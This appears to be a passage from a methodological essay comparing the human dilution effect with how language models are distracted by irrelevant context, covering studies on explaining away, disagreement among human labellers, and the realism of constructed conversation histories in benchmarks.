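If people make the same mistakes, a poor score may reflect the difficulty of the task more than a fault in the model. The dilution effect is the best-studied example of such a mistake. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported in 1981 that people made less extreme predictions about somebody when useless details accompanied a useful one, although by Bayes' rule the useless details should not have changed the predictions.

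Psychologists still disagree about what causes the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful information. Several explanations they have considered also apply to language models. One is that people expect what they are told to be relevant. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless gave people good or bad information about a product, with or without useless details. The details weakened the effect of the useful information, except when the researchers gave people reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied.

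That apparently strong support for Grice is disputed. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found weak support at best. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original result. Another study, *The dilution effect*, used witness testimony to minimise conversational cues and still found the effect. An expectation of relevance may contribute to dilution in people, but it probably isn't the whole cause.

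Another possibility is that the supposedly useless details were relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the details in the 1981 study made the person seem less typical of the group the prediction relied on. With more typical details, they could remove or even reverse the effect. A distractor that unintentionally changes the question creates the same problem.

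A poor score may also come from errors in the baseline condition. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the usual effect in five experiments but traced it to the condition *without* the useless evidence. People combined the two pieces of evidence accurately when they had both, but made errors when one was missing. A tester who looked only at the difference between the conditions would have wrongly attributed the errors to the condition with the useless evidence.

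The closest comparison for language models is *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), which gave more than 20 models the same problems that 48 American students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each problem has two independent causes of one effect, much as rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn. If nobody has looked at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on shouldn't change your estimate of the chance that it rained. People tend to change their estimate anyway, but most of the models didn't.

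If the lawn is wet, however, the sprinkler does matter, because it accounts for the water and makes rain less likely. Dettki and colleagues measured this as

explaining away = P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler on)

It was only about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models, so most models used the relevant evidence more, and the irrelevant evidence less, than the students did.

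The researchers then added irrelevant text to the models' problems, either nonsense or sentences from one of the other problems. With this text added, many models showed less explaining away, which resembles dilution because the relevant evidence had less effect. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away. But the students never saw the extra text, so the experiment can't show whether models are more or less easily distracted than people. The problems also leave out the exact probabilities, so they have no single correct answer, and the researchers could check only whether the answers followed the right pattern.

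Other comparisons of people and models give mixed results. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier study had overestimated people and underestimated models. Both people and weaker models had most trouble with questions that invited a reasonable but unstated inference, which fits the relevance argument. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They slow down but stay accurate, even with long lists, whereas Neuroscience News reports that Patel and colleagues found GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 91% with five mismatched words to 57% with ten. The distraction in this task is part of the item itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about conversation history.

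A fair comparison would give people and models the same distractors. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) offers a workable design for reworded problems. The study split 35 young people with experience of mathematics competitions into five groups and gave each group a different pack of 25 problems, with the variations spread evenly among the packs. This kept the work manageable for each person. However, the study compared the best model with the top five people in each group, which is weak evidence about typical models or typical people. It would also be hard to ask anyone to read 64,000 tokens of unrelated chat before a physics question.

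### Do people agree that a question is open?

An underdetermination test depends on its labels being right. Anyone can check the labels for a medical score with a fixed threshold, but the label for a question like the one about Dana is somebody's judgment.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, measured how much such judgments vary. They took 105 questions from COPA, an existing test of common sense. Each question has a situation and two possible results. They paired each situation with each of its results, which gave 210 pairs of statements, such as that a drought occurred in a region and that the crops perished. For each pair, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second statement was, given the first.

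People mostly agreed when something was very likely or very unlikely, but they never closely agreed that anything had a medium likelihood. The variation wasn't just carelessness, because when a new group rated 30 of the pairs, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and the spread of answers was similar.

This is a problem for anyone who scores a model's confidence against a single "human" figure, but it affects labels less. If one reader thinks there is a 35% chance that the office dismissed Dana and another says 60%, both still regard the question as open. Readers are most likely to dispute a label when the evidence is nearly conclusive. For example, if a doctor's notes don't mention a stroke, a reader has to decide whether that means there wasn't one.

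Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated the same pairs 30 times each. Their ratings matched people's well at the two ends of the scale, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle, though GPT-5 avoided the middle least. A new group of people was able to reproduce the middle ratings. This fits the evidence that models too readily treat open questions as settled. Disagreement among people doesn't explain the result, because the models' typical answers differed from people's.

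Kamath and colleagues also report that the models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's. That comparison is less fair because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people, and one person would presumably give much the same answer each time.

Labels for irrelevance can be just as uncertain. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the two models that checked the distractors had a κ of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this κ measures agreement on whether to keep or reject each distractor, the models disagreed on about a quarter of them. A tester can have several people label each item independently and keep only the items they agree on, as Yoon and colleagues did for BenchPreS. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes borderline cases, which may be common in real conversations.

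### How realistic are the histories?

Most of these tests use constructed histories, not conversations the tested model actually had. In the GPQA study, every model received the same replies, which came either from an answer key or from chatbots such as Vicuna and Llama 2. Kawarada and colleagues used reference answers as the earlier replies. In the speech study, the model's only reply to each recording was "Understood."

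Fixed replies make comparisons between models fair and keep a model's early mistakes from spoiling its later answers. But real histories contain such mistakes, and Pagadala and colleagues showed that a single confident error can make a model less likely to abstain later. Tests with correct replies therefore probably understate this harm.

Other simplifications may exaggerate the problem. Testers often join unrelated conversations at random, whereas a real user might write "Something else" before changing the subject. Sinha and colleagues found that a linking phrase made the change easier for models to detect. Few real users work through 64,000 tokens of law and history questions before asking about chemistry. The ordinary chats in the GPQA study are more realistic, but they come from many different people, so the model has to handle a user whose interests and writing style keep changing.

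The age of the models also matters because older models may rely more on guessing. GPT-4o answered only 52.4% of the GPQA questions correctly with no history. If it answered each question either reliably or by guessing at random among the four options, it answered about 36.5% reliably and guessed another 15.9% correctly. Nearly a third of its right answers would then be lucky, and almost any change to the input could alter them. When the same questions are run with and without history, new lucky guesses would replace many of those losses, but right answers based on partial knowledge would be just as easily lost and harder to replace.

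A newer model could score better on a distractor test because it is better at science, even if it is no better at ignoring irrelevant conversation. When the questions are easy for a model, fewer of its correct answers are fragile enough for a distractor to change. To compare an old model with a new one, a tester should use questions that each model gets right about equally often without distractors, which usually means giving the newer model harder questions.
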